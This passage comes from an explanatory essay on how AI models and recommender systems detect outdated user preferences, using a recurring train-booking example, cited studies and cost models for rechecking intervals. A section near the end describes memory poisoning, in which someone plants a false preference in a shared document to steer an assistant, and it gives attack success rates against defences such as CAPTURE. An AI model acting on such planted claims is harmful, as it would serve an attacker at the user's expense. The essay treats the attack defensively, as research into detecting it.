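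Users complain about some outdated preferences as soon as the assistant acts on them. Once the nursery starts, for example, the user might cancel the 7 a.m. train 95% of the time. A single cancellation then divides the odds by 19, which lowers a confidence of 0.98 to about 0.72, and the assistant asks the following Sunday. An outdated preference is more likely to go uncorrected for months if the results are tolerable, such as a hotel slightly too far from the office. Each of these mistakes does less harm, but there can be many more of them.

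### How often people accept what they do not want

Recommenders can measure this by asking people about individual videos. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey, shown in randomly chosen viewing sessions, that asks how well a video matches the person's interests. Meta had previously used rules to infer interests from behaviour. When those rules identified a video as a true interest, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time.

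Meta's other figures imply that about 39% of the surveyed videos matched the viewer's interests. A positive result from the rules raised that to 48%, so it multiplied the odds of a match by only about 1.4. That isn't much more than the 1.19 for an accepted train.

Meta then trained a model on the survey answers. When the model predicted a match, it was right 63.2% of the time, and by the same calculation, such a prediction multiplied the odds of a match by about 2.6. In a test with more than 10 million users, adding its predictions to the ranking increased high survey ratings by 5.4% and reduced low ones by 6.84%. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) also reports improvements from training on questionnaires in a seven-day test on 5.1% of a short-video platform's traffic.

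Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, asked people whether they were likely to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries, from people who had skipped the video as well as people who had watched it. The answers were only weakly related to likes, watch time or any other behaviour the platform recorded. Mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, is zero when the two are unrelated, and it was below 0.15 for every behaviour. In a 14-day test, ranking videos partly by predicted answers reduced "not interested" taps by 2.6%.

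Random surveys also cover videos the recommender was confident about, but only those it showed. They can reveal that someone no longer enjoys what she watches, but not what she would enjoy instead.

*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) examines why inferences from behaviour go wrong. It describes a system at Meta that infers people's interests from what they have watched, lists them in plain words, and lets people correct the list. When 393 users reviewed 7,261 displayed interests, about 88.5% were accurate. Of the interests that users rejected, 41% came from content they had viewed without being interested in it, and 29% were passing interests.

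The passing interests are the closest match to stale beliefs, and they made up about 3% of everything displayed. Interests inferred from content that people watched without caring about made up about 5%, so misreading acceptance caused somewhat more errors in this sample than the passage of time did. The two causes can also combine, because someone who has lost an interest may keep watching what the recommender offers.

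### What happens when the system learns from its own choices

Each new version of a recommender learns from users' reactions to earlier recommendations. Chaney and colleagues simulated the consequences in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017). *T-RECS* (2021) re-ran the simulation and describes its design. At each of 100 steps, the system adds 10 new items, and each simulated user picks one item from a list of recommendations. Users know only roughly how much they would enjoy each item, and its position in the list also affects their choice. The recommender either learns once, after 50 steps, or keeps learning as new choices come in.

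In a simulation, a recommender that learned from choices it had influenced made users behave more alike than they would have if each had received the items that suited them best. Users did not enjoy their choices correspondingly more. The simulation doesn't test changing tastes, but it shows how a system can keep collecting data without serving people better.

Selective feedback also affects how developers test a replacement. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) describes an earlier study in which Jadidinejad and colleagues examined models trained or tested on feedback collected by an existing recommender. The results correlated strongly with that recommender's behaviour. If it favoured popular items, for instance, the recorded choices were mostly of popular items. The same problem arises with an assistant if a developer scores a new version by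 how well it predicts past bookings. A version that always chose the 7 a.m. train would do very well, because the old version had booked that train every week.

### Showing people something different

The sleep campaign gave the Chinese platform new information by accident. Recommenders can also collect such information on purpose through exploration, showing people items outside their known interests to see how they react.

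Other parts of a recommender system can hold back suggestions based on new interests. In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026), a language model summarised people's known interests on a large video platform and suggested new ones. People watched more videos on new topics as a result. But videos found through the new interests received 40.91% fewer impressions than those found through known interests, apparently because the ranking models that made the final selection were poor at surfacing them. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) notes a similar problem: models designed to explore are still part of the feedback loop if they learn from the moves between interests that already occur on a platform.

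The choice of what to explore matters too. In *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested several approaches on a Google platform with billions of users. One rewarded the recommender for high entropy, meaning choices spread more evenly across all items. This made recommendations more varied, but people didn't enjoy them significantly more, and a stronger version made the results slightly worse.

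Another approach rewarded successful discoveries. If $R$ is the usual reward for a recommendation that a person enjoys, the recommender received

$$R' = \begin{cases} 4R & \text{if the topic was new to her in the past 7 days} \\ R & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The bonus multiplies the usual reward, so recommending a new topic earns nothing if the person ignores it. This approach significantly increased enjoyment and the number of days people returned. Over the six-week experiment, the range of topics people interacted with also grew relative to the control group's.

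On recorded data, the same approach had looked worse than the existing system, scoring 0.063 for accuracy instead of 0.070. Those records came from people's reactions to earlier recommendations, so identifying an interest that those recommendations hadn't covered did little to raise the score.

Chen and colleagues were looking for new interests and did not test whether old ones had lapsed. Exploration can still help with a stale belief, because someone offered an alternative may choose it. But a badly chosen train wastes a person's morning, rather than the few seconds it takes to swipe past a bad recommendation on a video platform.

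### Letting users correct the system

A user can also tell a recommender directly that it is wrong. *Does This Button Work?* (2022), from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, used data from 22,722 volunteers to examine how well this worked on YouTube. The table gives Mozilla's figures for the share of unwanted recommendations each control prevented.

| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
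|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

YouTube may have improved its controls since then. But if a button has little effect, people have less reason to press it, and a system that treats their silence as approval will become more confident.

Collecting complaints helps only if the system acts on them. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) reports a test lasting several months in the US and Canada, in which people could adjust their feed through conversation. Prompts that invited feedback increased clicks by 3.3%, but without the rest of the system they did not significantly improve the feed. The full system increased a measure called interest consumption by 0.16%.

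Guo and colleagues describe an editable list of interests, used on Instagram and Facebook, that has a larger effect. On the day people declared new interests on Instagram, the average user received a matching video for 79.6% of them. In a randomised test, switching off the components that respond to declarations lowered the rate of same-day matches by 33.5 percentage points. Users liked 11.55% of the matching videos, compared with 9.90% of other recommendations, but they skipped them within three seconds more often and spent 10% less time on each. A system that measured interest by watch time would score people as less interested in the topics they had asked for.

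Meta's system stores these corrections separately from its own inferences and gives them priority until the user changes them, which prevents the recommender from relearning an interest that someone has removed. A declared interest is good evidence when the user declares it, but it can become outdated like any other stored preference. Inferred interests can expire when the behaviour supporting them is too old, but declared interests can't. If a user adds painting in January and gives it up in June, the system will keep looking for painting videos until she removes the entry.

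### When recent behaviour is enough

Recommenders can catch many changes without asking anyone, because they have enough data on behaviour to give more weight to the most recent. The average user in the Chinese experiment received about 20 food videos a day and played about 30% of them. Suppose she loses interest in food and starts playing only 10%. If the recommender began with odds of 49 to 1 that she still liked these videos, the odds would fall to 9 to 1 after an average of about 15 videos, which she would receive in less than a day.

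An assistant given the true acceptance rates for the 7 a.m. train would need about 12 bookings for the same fall. Each booking provides slightly more evidence than a video, but 12 bookings take nearly three months.

Giving more weight to recent behaviour works badly when there is little of it. Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, studied more than 100 million film ratings by about half a million Netflix customers. He tried reducing the weight of old ratings at various rates, and predictions were best with no reduction. People's tastes did change, but many old preferences persisted, and old ratings also showed which films tended to appeal to the same people. With only about 200 ratings per person, losing some of this information did more harm than good. An assistant that makes one booking a week would need almost four years to collect 200 observations.

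Koren's solution was to keep all the ratings and model how each person changed. He described the taste of user $u$ for a feature $k$, such as comedy, on day $t$ as

$$p_{uk}(t) = p_{uk} + \alpha_{uk}\,\text{dev}_u(t) + p_{uk,t}.$$

The first term represents her stable taste, the second a gradual drift away from it, and the third a deviation on that day alone. With 10 features per film, this model was more accurate than a basic model that had 200 features but did not account for time.

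Much of the apparent change lasted only a day. In a simpler model of how generously each person rated films, allowing for gradual drift reduced the typical error from 0.9771 to 0.9731 stars, and adding one-day effects reduced it to 0.9605. A one-day effect might come from a person's mood, or from someone else in the household using the account. A system that treated every unusual day as a new preference would often be wrong.

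An assistant that acts once a week can't easily tell an unusual day from a lasting change. If it weights its observations with a 30-day half-life, its estimate rests on the equivalent of about seven bookings, whereas a recommender with the same half-life would have almost 900 food videos. A user who now prefers a later train has a 21% chance of accepting all seven bookings, and one who still likes the 7 a.m. train has a 30% chance of turning down at least one.

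Even a large platform can't use recent behaviour to detect that a user has come to like something it no longer shows her. If a recommender stopped offering her opera after she skipped it two years ago, it can give those skips less weight, but it has no newer reactions to opera to use instead.

The assistant has newer reactions from the user, but only to the train it chose. If it gives more weight to the latest bookings, it relies mostly on the weeks when she accepted the 7 a.m. train after she had stopped wanting it.

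## Ways to recheck beliefs the agent is confident in

An assistant may be sure that a user prefers the 7 a.m. train. If she changes her mind but doesn't complain or give any clue in her messages, the assistant can find out only by testing a belief it has no reason to doubt. Methods for doing this differ mainly in what prompts the test.

| What prompts the recheck | Changes it can catch | Main cost |
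|---|---|---|
| Time since the last answer | Any, after a delay | Regular questions, most of which confirm the belief |
| Chance | Any, after an unpredictable delay | The same, with uneven gaps |
| News about the user | Those that leave a clue | Computation, plus a question if the clue is unclear |
| Feedback that contradicts the belief | Those the user objects to | Several bad results first |
| The user reading through her stored preferences | Those she notices | Her time, if she opens the list at all |

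### Asking after a set number of bookings

Suppose the assistant books one train a week, the preference has a 2% chance of changing each week, and an answer makes the assistant certain again. A question still costs 1 unit and a wrong booking 10, and the user doesn't correct wrong bookings. If the assistant asks at every $n$th booking, it pays for one question and then makes $n-1$ bookings on an ageing answer. Its average loss per week is

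$$A(n) = \frac{1}{n}\left[c + L\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\bigl(1-(1-h)^k\bigr)\right].$$

| When the assistant asks | Average loss per week |
|---|---|
| Every booking | 1.00 |
| Every second booking | 0.60 |
| Every third booking | 0.53 |
| Every fourth booking | 0.55 |
| Every sixth booking | 0.65 |
| Every tenth booking | 0.95 |
| Never | 4.1 in week 26, 6.5 in week 52, and still rising |

Asking at every third booking gives the lowest expected loss. In each three-week cycle, the assistant loses 1 unit on the question, an expected 0.2 on the next booking (a 2% chance of a 10-unit mistake) and about 0.4 on the one after that. The total is 1.6 units, or 0.53 a week.

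An assistant that uses the ask threshold waits longer to ask, even if it lowers its confidence at the right rate. Its confidence is 0.904 at the fifth booking after an answer and 0.886 at the sixth, so it asks at every sixth booking and loses 23% more than it needs to.

The threshold doesn't account for how an answer would improve later bookings. Postponing the question by a week adds the expected loss from one more booking and spreads the total over one more week. This lowers the weekly average only if the added loss is smaller than that average. The assistant should therefore ask when the expected loss from the next booking exceeds 0.53, the lowest weekly average it can achieve, rather than 1. That raises the threshold from 0.9 to 0.947, and the assistant's confidence falls below 0.947 at the third booking.

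### How the best interval changes

If changes are rare, the best interval is roughly

$$n \approx \sqrt{\frac{2c}{hL}}$$

bookings, while the ordinary ask threshold waits for roughly $c/(hL)$. The next table changes one number at a time and gives exact results for both.

| Setting | Best interval | Loss per week | Interval under the ask threshold | Loss per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 3 | 0.53 | 6 | 0.65 |
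| A wrong booking costs 100 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| A wrong booking costs 2 | 7 | 0.26 | 35 | 0.58 |
| A question costs 0.25 | 2 | 0.23 | 2 | 0.23 |
| A question costs 2 | 5 | 0.79 | 12 | 1.20 |
| The hazard rate is 0.5% | 6 | 0.29 | 22 | 0.55 |
| The hazard rate is 0.1% | 14 | 0.14 | 106 | 0.52 |

The ask threshold works well when mistakes are serious or questions are a small burden, since the agent then asks often under either rule. It works worst for preferences that change slowly. The agent doesn't ask until the expected weekly loss has risen from zero to match the burden of a question, so it loses about half that amount in an average week, however slowly the preference changes.

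The interval doesn't have to be exact. If a designer assumes a hazard rate of 0.5% when the true rate is 2%, the assistant will ask at every sixth booking, which raises the weekly loss from 0.53 to 0.65. Assuming 2% when the true rate is 0.5% raises it from 0.29 to 0.38. A larger error, such as assuming 0.1% when the true rate is 2%, raises the weekly loss to 1.27, which is more than the loss from asking every time.

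Rechecking can be worthwhile even when questions are very unwelcome. If a question carried a penalty of 10 units, the same as a wrong booking, the ask threshold would be zero, so the assistant would never ask. But asking at every eleventh booking would result in an average penalty of 1.85 units a week, while never asking results in an average of 2.3 units a week over the first six months and more after that.

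The right interval between checks also depends on how often the agent uses the preference. If a hotel preference has a 2% chance of changing each week and the agent uses it once a year, it has a 65% chance of changing between uses. The agent should ask about it every time, which means only one question a year.

### Asking at random

A timer needs a hazard rate, and if the designer sets that rate to zero, the timer never goes off. Random rechecks work without any estimate. If the assistant asks at each booking with probability $r$, its average weekly loss in the long run is

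$$rc + (1-r)\,\frac{hL}{h + r - rh}.$$

The first term is the cost of the questions. The second is the expected loss from bookings where the assistant relies on the user's last answer, which may be one week or twenty weeks old.

With the original numbers, asking at random a third of the time leads to a loss of 0.72 a week, and the best probability, about 44%, lowers that to 0.69. Asking on a timer lowers it to 0.53, because random gaps between questions are sometimes too long and sometimes so short that the question is wasted.

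In return, a bad assumption can't make the assistant miss a change forever. If it asks at 10% of bookings, it takes ten bookings on average to find a change, whatever the designer believed about the hazard rate. That is slow for a preference with a 2% chance of changing each week, where the loss is 1.63 a week. With a 0.1% chance, the loss is 0.19 a week, not much more than the 0.14 with a perfectly set timer.

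Random questions also help set the timer. Like random queries in active learning, they test beliefs the agent is confident in, so a provider could use the answers to estimate hazard rates. It could then switch to timers and keep a few random questions in case the rates change.

### Reviewing related beliefs when news arrives

An agent that rechecks only on a timer or at random doesn't take into account what the user says. If she mentions that her daughter's nursery opens at 8, her train preference may have changed, and the assistant shouldn't wait two more weeks for the next scheduled check to ask about it.

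CUPMem, the prototype memory system that Chao and colleagues built alongside STALE, reviews old beliefs when new information arrives. It stores beliefs under a fixed set of broad areas of life and specific slots within them. It would handle the nursery message roughly as follows.

1. It extracts possible updates from the conversation, such as a new commitment on weekday mornings.
2. It collects the old beliefs that the update might affect. These include beliefs in the same slot, beliefs in areas that a language model judges to depend on it, such as commuting, and a limited number from a search of the whole memory.
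3. A language model then gives each of these beliefs one of four verdicts. *Keep* leaves it active, *stale* archives it, *replace* substitutes a new value, and *unknown* means that the old value is no longer safe to use but nothing has settled the new one.
4. When the user later makes a request, the system relies only on active beliefs. It treats stale ones as history and doesn't let an unresolved slot fall back on its old value.

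Similarity search lacks the second step. That step can connect a message about a nursery to the train preference because the system looks for consequences as well as similar words. "Prefers the 7 a.m. train" should then get the verdict *unknown*, since the message doesn't show which train the user wants now.

With CUPMem, GPT-4o-mini's overall score on STALE rose from 8.7% to 68.0%, but the improvement was very uneven. The table averages the results for direct and propagated conflicts. It also includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, which read the full history without a memory system.

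| Type of question | GPT-4o-mini alone | GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks outright about the old belief | 19.8% | 90.0% | 80.5% |
| Assumes the old belief | 0.0% | 76.5% | 22.0% |
| Ordinary request | 6.3% | 37.5% | 63.0% |

The request "Book my train for tomorrow" belongs in the last row, where the weaker model with CUPMem did much worse than the stronger model without it. This is probably because the first two types of question mention the old belief, which gives the system something to block. An ordinary request doesn't mention it, so the model has to infer that the change matters.

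The verdict *unknown* could be more useful than these scores suggest, though STALE doesn't test this. It turns a belief the agent was sure of into a gap it knows about, and agents are better at asking about gaps.

Event-triggered reviews also reduce the loss from using a timer. Suppose reviews catch three-quarters of the changes before they cause a wrong booking. Changes they miss then occur at 0.5% a week instead of 2%, so the assistant can ask at every sixth booking and lose 0.29 a week instead of 0.53. Questions prompted by news add about 0.015 a week to the loss, or 0.06 if three in four are false alarms. The total is still much lower than with the timer alone, though the share of real changes that leave a usable clue is unknown.

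### Revoking a belief after contradicting evidence

Another approach is to drop a belief once enough evidence has gone against it. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, describe a memory system that does this. It gives each belief a key, which identifies what the belief is about, and a value. "Monday departure" could be a key and "7 a.m." its value. The system counts how many later observations support the value ($s$) and how many contradict it ($f$), and it estimates the chance that the belief is valid as

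$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}.$$

This is Laplace's rule again, and it is slow for the same reason. TEPA revokes a belief when $q$ falls below 0.3, but after 49 Mondays on the 7 a.m. train, that would take 116 contradictions, or more than two years of Mondays. A second test therefore uses only recent outcomes and revokes the belief if fewer than 34% of them support it. If it uses the last three, two contradictions are enough. Revoked beliefs stay in an archive, so the system can restore one if new evidence supports it again.

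A fuller version, TEPA-Full, also tests a new belief before using it. By default, it runs three trials: one where the belief should help, one where it could do harm, and one in an unrelated area that the belief shouldn't affect.

Zhou and colleagues tested TEPA on sequences of 160 simulated tasks in which the right answer reversed for a while and then changed back. In one test, the agent had to learn which tool worked. During the reversal, TEPA succeeded 95% of the time and an agent with no memory succeeded 31% of the time. An agent that kept all its memories active succeeded only 21% of the time, because outdated memories were worse than none. When TEPA couldn't revoke beliefs, its success rate also fell to 21%.

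The results were weaker for changed user preferences, where TEPA-Full's overall success rate of 91.0% was statistically indistinguishable from that of an agent with no memory. During the reversal, TEPA-Full succeeded in 87.2% of tasks, compared with 83.7% for the agent with no memory and 13.8% for one that kept everything active. The agent with no memory presumably did well because fresh feedback in each session determined the right answer. The test therefore shows that revocation can stop an old preference from doing harm, but it doesn't show that remembering preferences helped.

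"Book my train for tomorrow" contains no such feedback, so an assistant without memory would have to ask or guess. Forgetting everything is not a general solution. On the tool-use tasks of *VitaBench 2.0*, two agents succeeded in 8–9% of attempts on average without memory and in 33–36% with records from HabitusMem, the system by Lu and colleagues.

TEPA would not detect that a message about nursery hours affects a train preference. It treats two observations as conflicting only if they have the same key and different values, and these two have different keys. It also depends on contradictions, and a user who tolerates the 7 a.m. train seldom provides them.

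An assistant could look for evidence against its belief by experimenting, but with real bookings the expected loss is high. If its confidence that the user still wants the 7 a.m. train is 0.94, booking the 8:30 to see how she reacts has an expected loss of 9.4 units. Showing her both trains and letting her pick gives the same information, with about the same loss as asking a question.

### Recording that a preference is gone

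When the assistant rechecks a preference, the user may confirm it, name a new one, or say that the old one no longer applies without offering a replacement. The third answer is the hardest to store, because the assistant may learn the old preference again from past messages if it deletes the record, and may continue to act on the preference if it keeps the record.

HabitusMem's status field can mark a preference as retracted. In one example, a user asks the assistant to forget that she prefers modernist architecture to colonial styles, and later asks for buildings to study before a renovation. Three of the four possible replies bring up the old preference in different words. The retracted record helped the agent recognise and reject all three.

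In a controlled test, agents usually answered incorrectly after a preference was withdrawn, even though the withdrawal was on record. Lu and colleagues wrote short histories on ten topics in which a preference stayed active, changed or was withdrawn. HabitusMem recorded the withdrawal correctly in all ten cases, but of the two agents that read its records, one answered only one of the ten questions correctly and the other only two. Both answered nine of ten correctly when a new preference had replaced the old one. Withdrawals may be harder because they rule something out without giving the agent anything to do instead. A version of the system that wrote plain sentences, with no status field, marked none of the withdrawals.

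If the user answers a recheck with "not the 7 a.m. any more, it depends on the day", it would be safer for the agent to remove the departure time from the information it uses for booking than to only add a note that she has withdrawn the preference. Her next booking request would then lack a departure time, and the agent's usual rule of asking when unsure would lead it to ask for one.

### Telling a real change from a planted one

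A system that revises its beliefs whenever it receives new information also lets outsiders change them. Suppose the assistant reads "She now prefers the coach" in a shared document. The user may have written it, a colleague may have written it as a joke, or someone may have planted it to influence the assistant.

When a new statement contradicts a stored belief, the system in *CAPTURE* can keep the old belief, add a new one, limit the old one to certain situations, revise it, quarantine the new claim until something confirms it, or ask the user. It estimates a probability for each of these six actions and asks the user when the probabilities are too evenly spread. The cut-off is set so that it asks in at most one turn in twelve.

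The paper also derives when a question is worthwhile. Let $\zeta$ be the probability that the new claim is planted, $\kappa$ the cost of asking as a fraction of the cost of a wrong decision, and $\varepsilon$ the chance that the answer is wrong. The system should ask when

$$\min(\zeta,\ 1-\zeta) > \kappa + \varepsilon.$$

The left side is the chance of error if the system decides without asking. If $\kappa$ is 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.08, the system should ask when that chance exceeds 18%. This is the ask threshold adjusted for unreliable answers.

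In 480 simulated test conversations, CAPTURE acted on 83.5% of genuine preference changes and followed a planted preference in 11.5% of attacks. A memory that favoured the most recent statement acted on 85.7% of genuine changes but followed the planted preference in 51.6% of attacks. A filter that relied only on the user's own messages acted on 74.1% of genuine changes and followed the planted preference in 20.0% of attacks. Against an attacker who knew how the system worked, CAPTURE's failure rate rose to 24.7%, about the same as the filter's.

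Asking the user questions contributed to these results. Without questions, the share of genuine changes that CAPTURE acted on fell by 3.6 percentage points. Letting a simpler memory system ask at a similar rate reduced its failures under attack from 34.8% to 30.5%. Questions probably help because they go directly to the user, and an attacker who can edit a document usually can't answer for her. The simulated answers were right 92% of the time, and real users might be less reliable.

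However, only a contradiction triggers these questions. *CAPTURE* counts a change as genuine only if the user expresses or confirms it, so it excludes the user who has stopped liking early mornings without saying so. An assistant would still need to ask questions on a timer or at random to find out that her preference had changed. Those questions could also uncover a planted preference already in memory, as long as the user read them carefully.

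### Getting the agent to ask

Letting the language model decide when to recheck would probably not work well, since models ask too little even when information is missing. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen and colleagues) includes tasks where the agent has to notice that information is missing and then ask the user for it or look it up. Claude models averaged 27.4 on these tasks and 46.0 on tasks that only required applying preferences.

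Ordinary software can run the timer instead. It only needs to store the date of the user's last answer and prompt the agent to include a question once the interval for that kind of preference has passed. Explicit instructions can be very effective. One sentence about which memories to verify made Nakayashiki's models check the outdated constraint almost every time.

Instructions can also prevent rechecks. In the tool-use tests of HabitusMem, Lu and colleagues told the agents, whichever memory system they used, not to ask for information already in memory. This saves the user from repeating herself when the memory is right, but it also stops the agent from asking whether a remembered preference has changed. A designer could keep the instruction and add an exception for preferences the user hasn't confirmed recently.

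The agent must also be able to use the answer. When Chen and colleagues gave Claude models the user's true preferences, their average score was still only 51.2. Rechecks would therefore have helped much less on these tasks than on a simple train booking, where the agent needs little besides the answer.

### Too many questions

The most obvious objection is that people will get tired of being asked. One question every three weeks sounds tolerable, but an assistant that makes ten bookings a week and rechecks each kind of preference at every third use would ask more than three questions a week. Each question may also become more annoying as questions become more frequent. The calculations above ignore this because they give every question the same penalty of 1 unit.

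A cap on questions helps only if the assistant chooses well which preferences to ask about. If it applied CAPTURE's limit of one in twelve evenly to the train bookings, it would lose 1.11 units a week, more than if it asked every time. For a preference that changes at 0.5% a week, the loss under the same limit would be 0.35, close to the minimum of 0.29. The assistant should therefore save its questions for preferences that change quickly or lead to serious mistakes, and rarely ask about the stable ones.

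The agent could also ask about several preferences at once. If confirming five together takes 2 units of effort instead of 5, each takes only 0.4 units. With the original numbers, the best interval then shortens to every second booking, and the loss from each preference falls to 0.30 a week.

Users can also review stored preferences, as ChatGPT and Meta already allow. Meta's users rejected about one in nine of the interests they reviewed, so a review can find errors fairly often. But users can't correct a list until they open it, and Illingworth didn't open his for months. A short prompt to review a few old entries would be more dependable than a settings page.

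How much questions bother people is one of the least certain numbers in these calculations. *CAPTURE* includes a study in which 40 people used an assistant for two to three weeks, but that assistant had no personal memory. The researchers later replayed the conversations through CAPTURE and used stored labels to answer its questions, so the study can't show whether people would have tolerated being asked.

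### Unreliable answers

Another objection is that people may say yes without thinking. If a user whose preference has changed still confirms the old one half the time out of habit, a yes should raise the assistant's confidence from 0.94 to only 0.97. The loss from asking at every third booking then rises from 0.53 to 1.08 a week, and the best interval becomes every second booking, with a loss of 0.98. That is nearly twice the original loss, but still far less than the loss from never asking. This calculation assumes that a user who answers carelessly once may answer carefully the next time, and asking more often won't help if the same user always says yes out of habit.

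The wording of the question can make mistaken confirmations more or less likely. "Shall I book your usual 7 a.m. train?" presupposes the old preference and takes one word to confirm. "Would you like the 7:00, the 7:30 or the 8:30 tomorrow?" requires the user to think about her morning. Suppose the second version costs 1.5 units instead of 1 but reduces mistaken confirmations from 50% to 10%. Asking it at every fourth booking would cost 0.75 units a week, so the extra effort would be worthwhile. A provider could measure the actual difference by randomly assigning the two wordings and comparing how often people choose a different train.

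A neutral question should still be easy to answer. The assistant can list the usual train first or mention that the user has taken it before, but either brings back some of the bias. For a routine booking, an occasional neutral question is probably better than a leading one every week.

A user may also be unsure what she wants. If she doesn't mind which train she takes, a wrong booking does little harm, and the assistant needn't ask often. If her circumstances have just changed, she may care a lot but not yet know which train suits her. In her child's first week of nursery, she might think the 8:00 will work and then discover that drop-off takes half an hour. The assistant should treat her first answer as provisional and ask again after a week or two, because a preference she has just formed is probably more likely to change in any given week than one she has held for a year. She will also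 find the question easier to answer once she has tried the 8:00 a few times.
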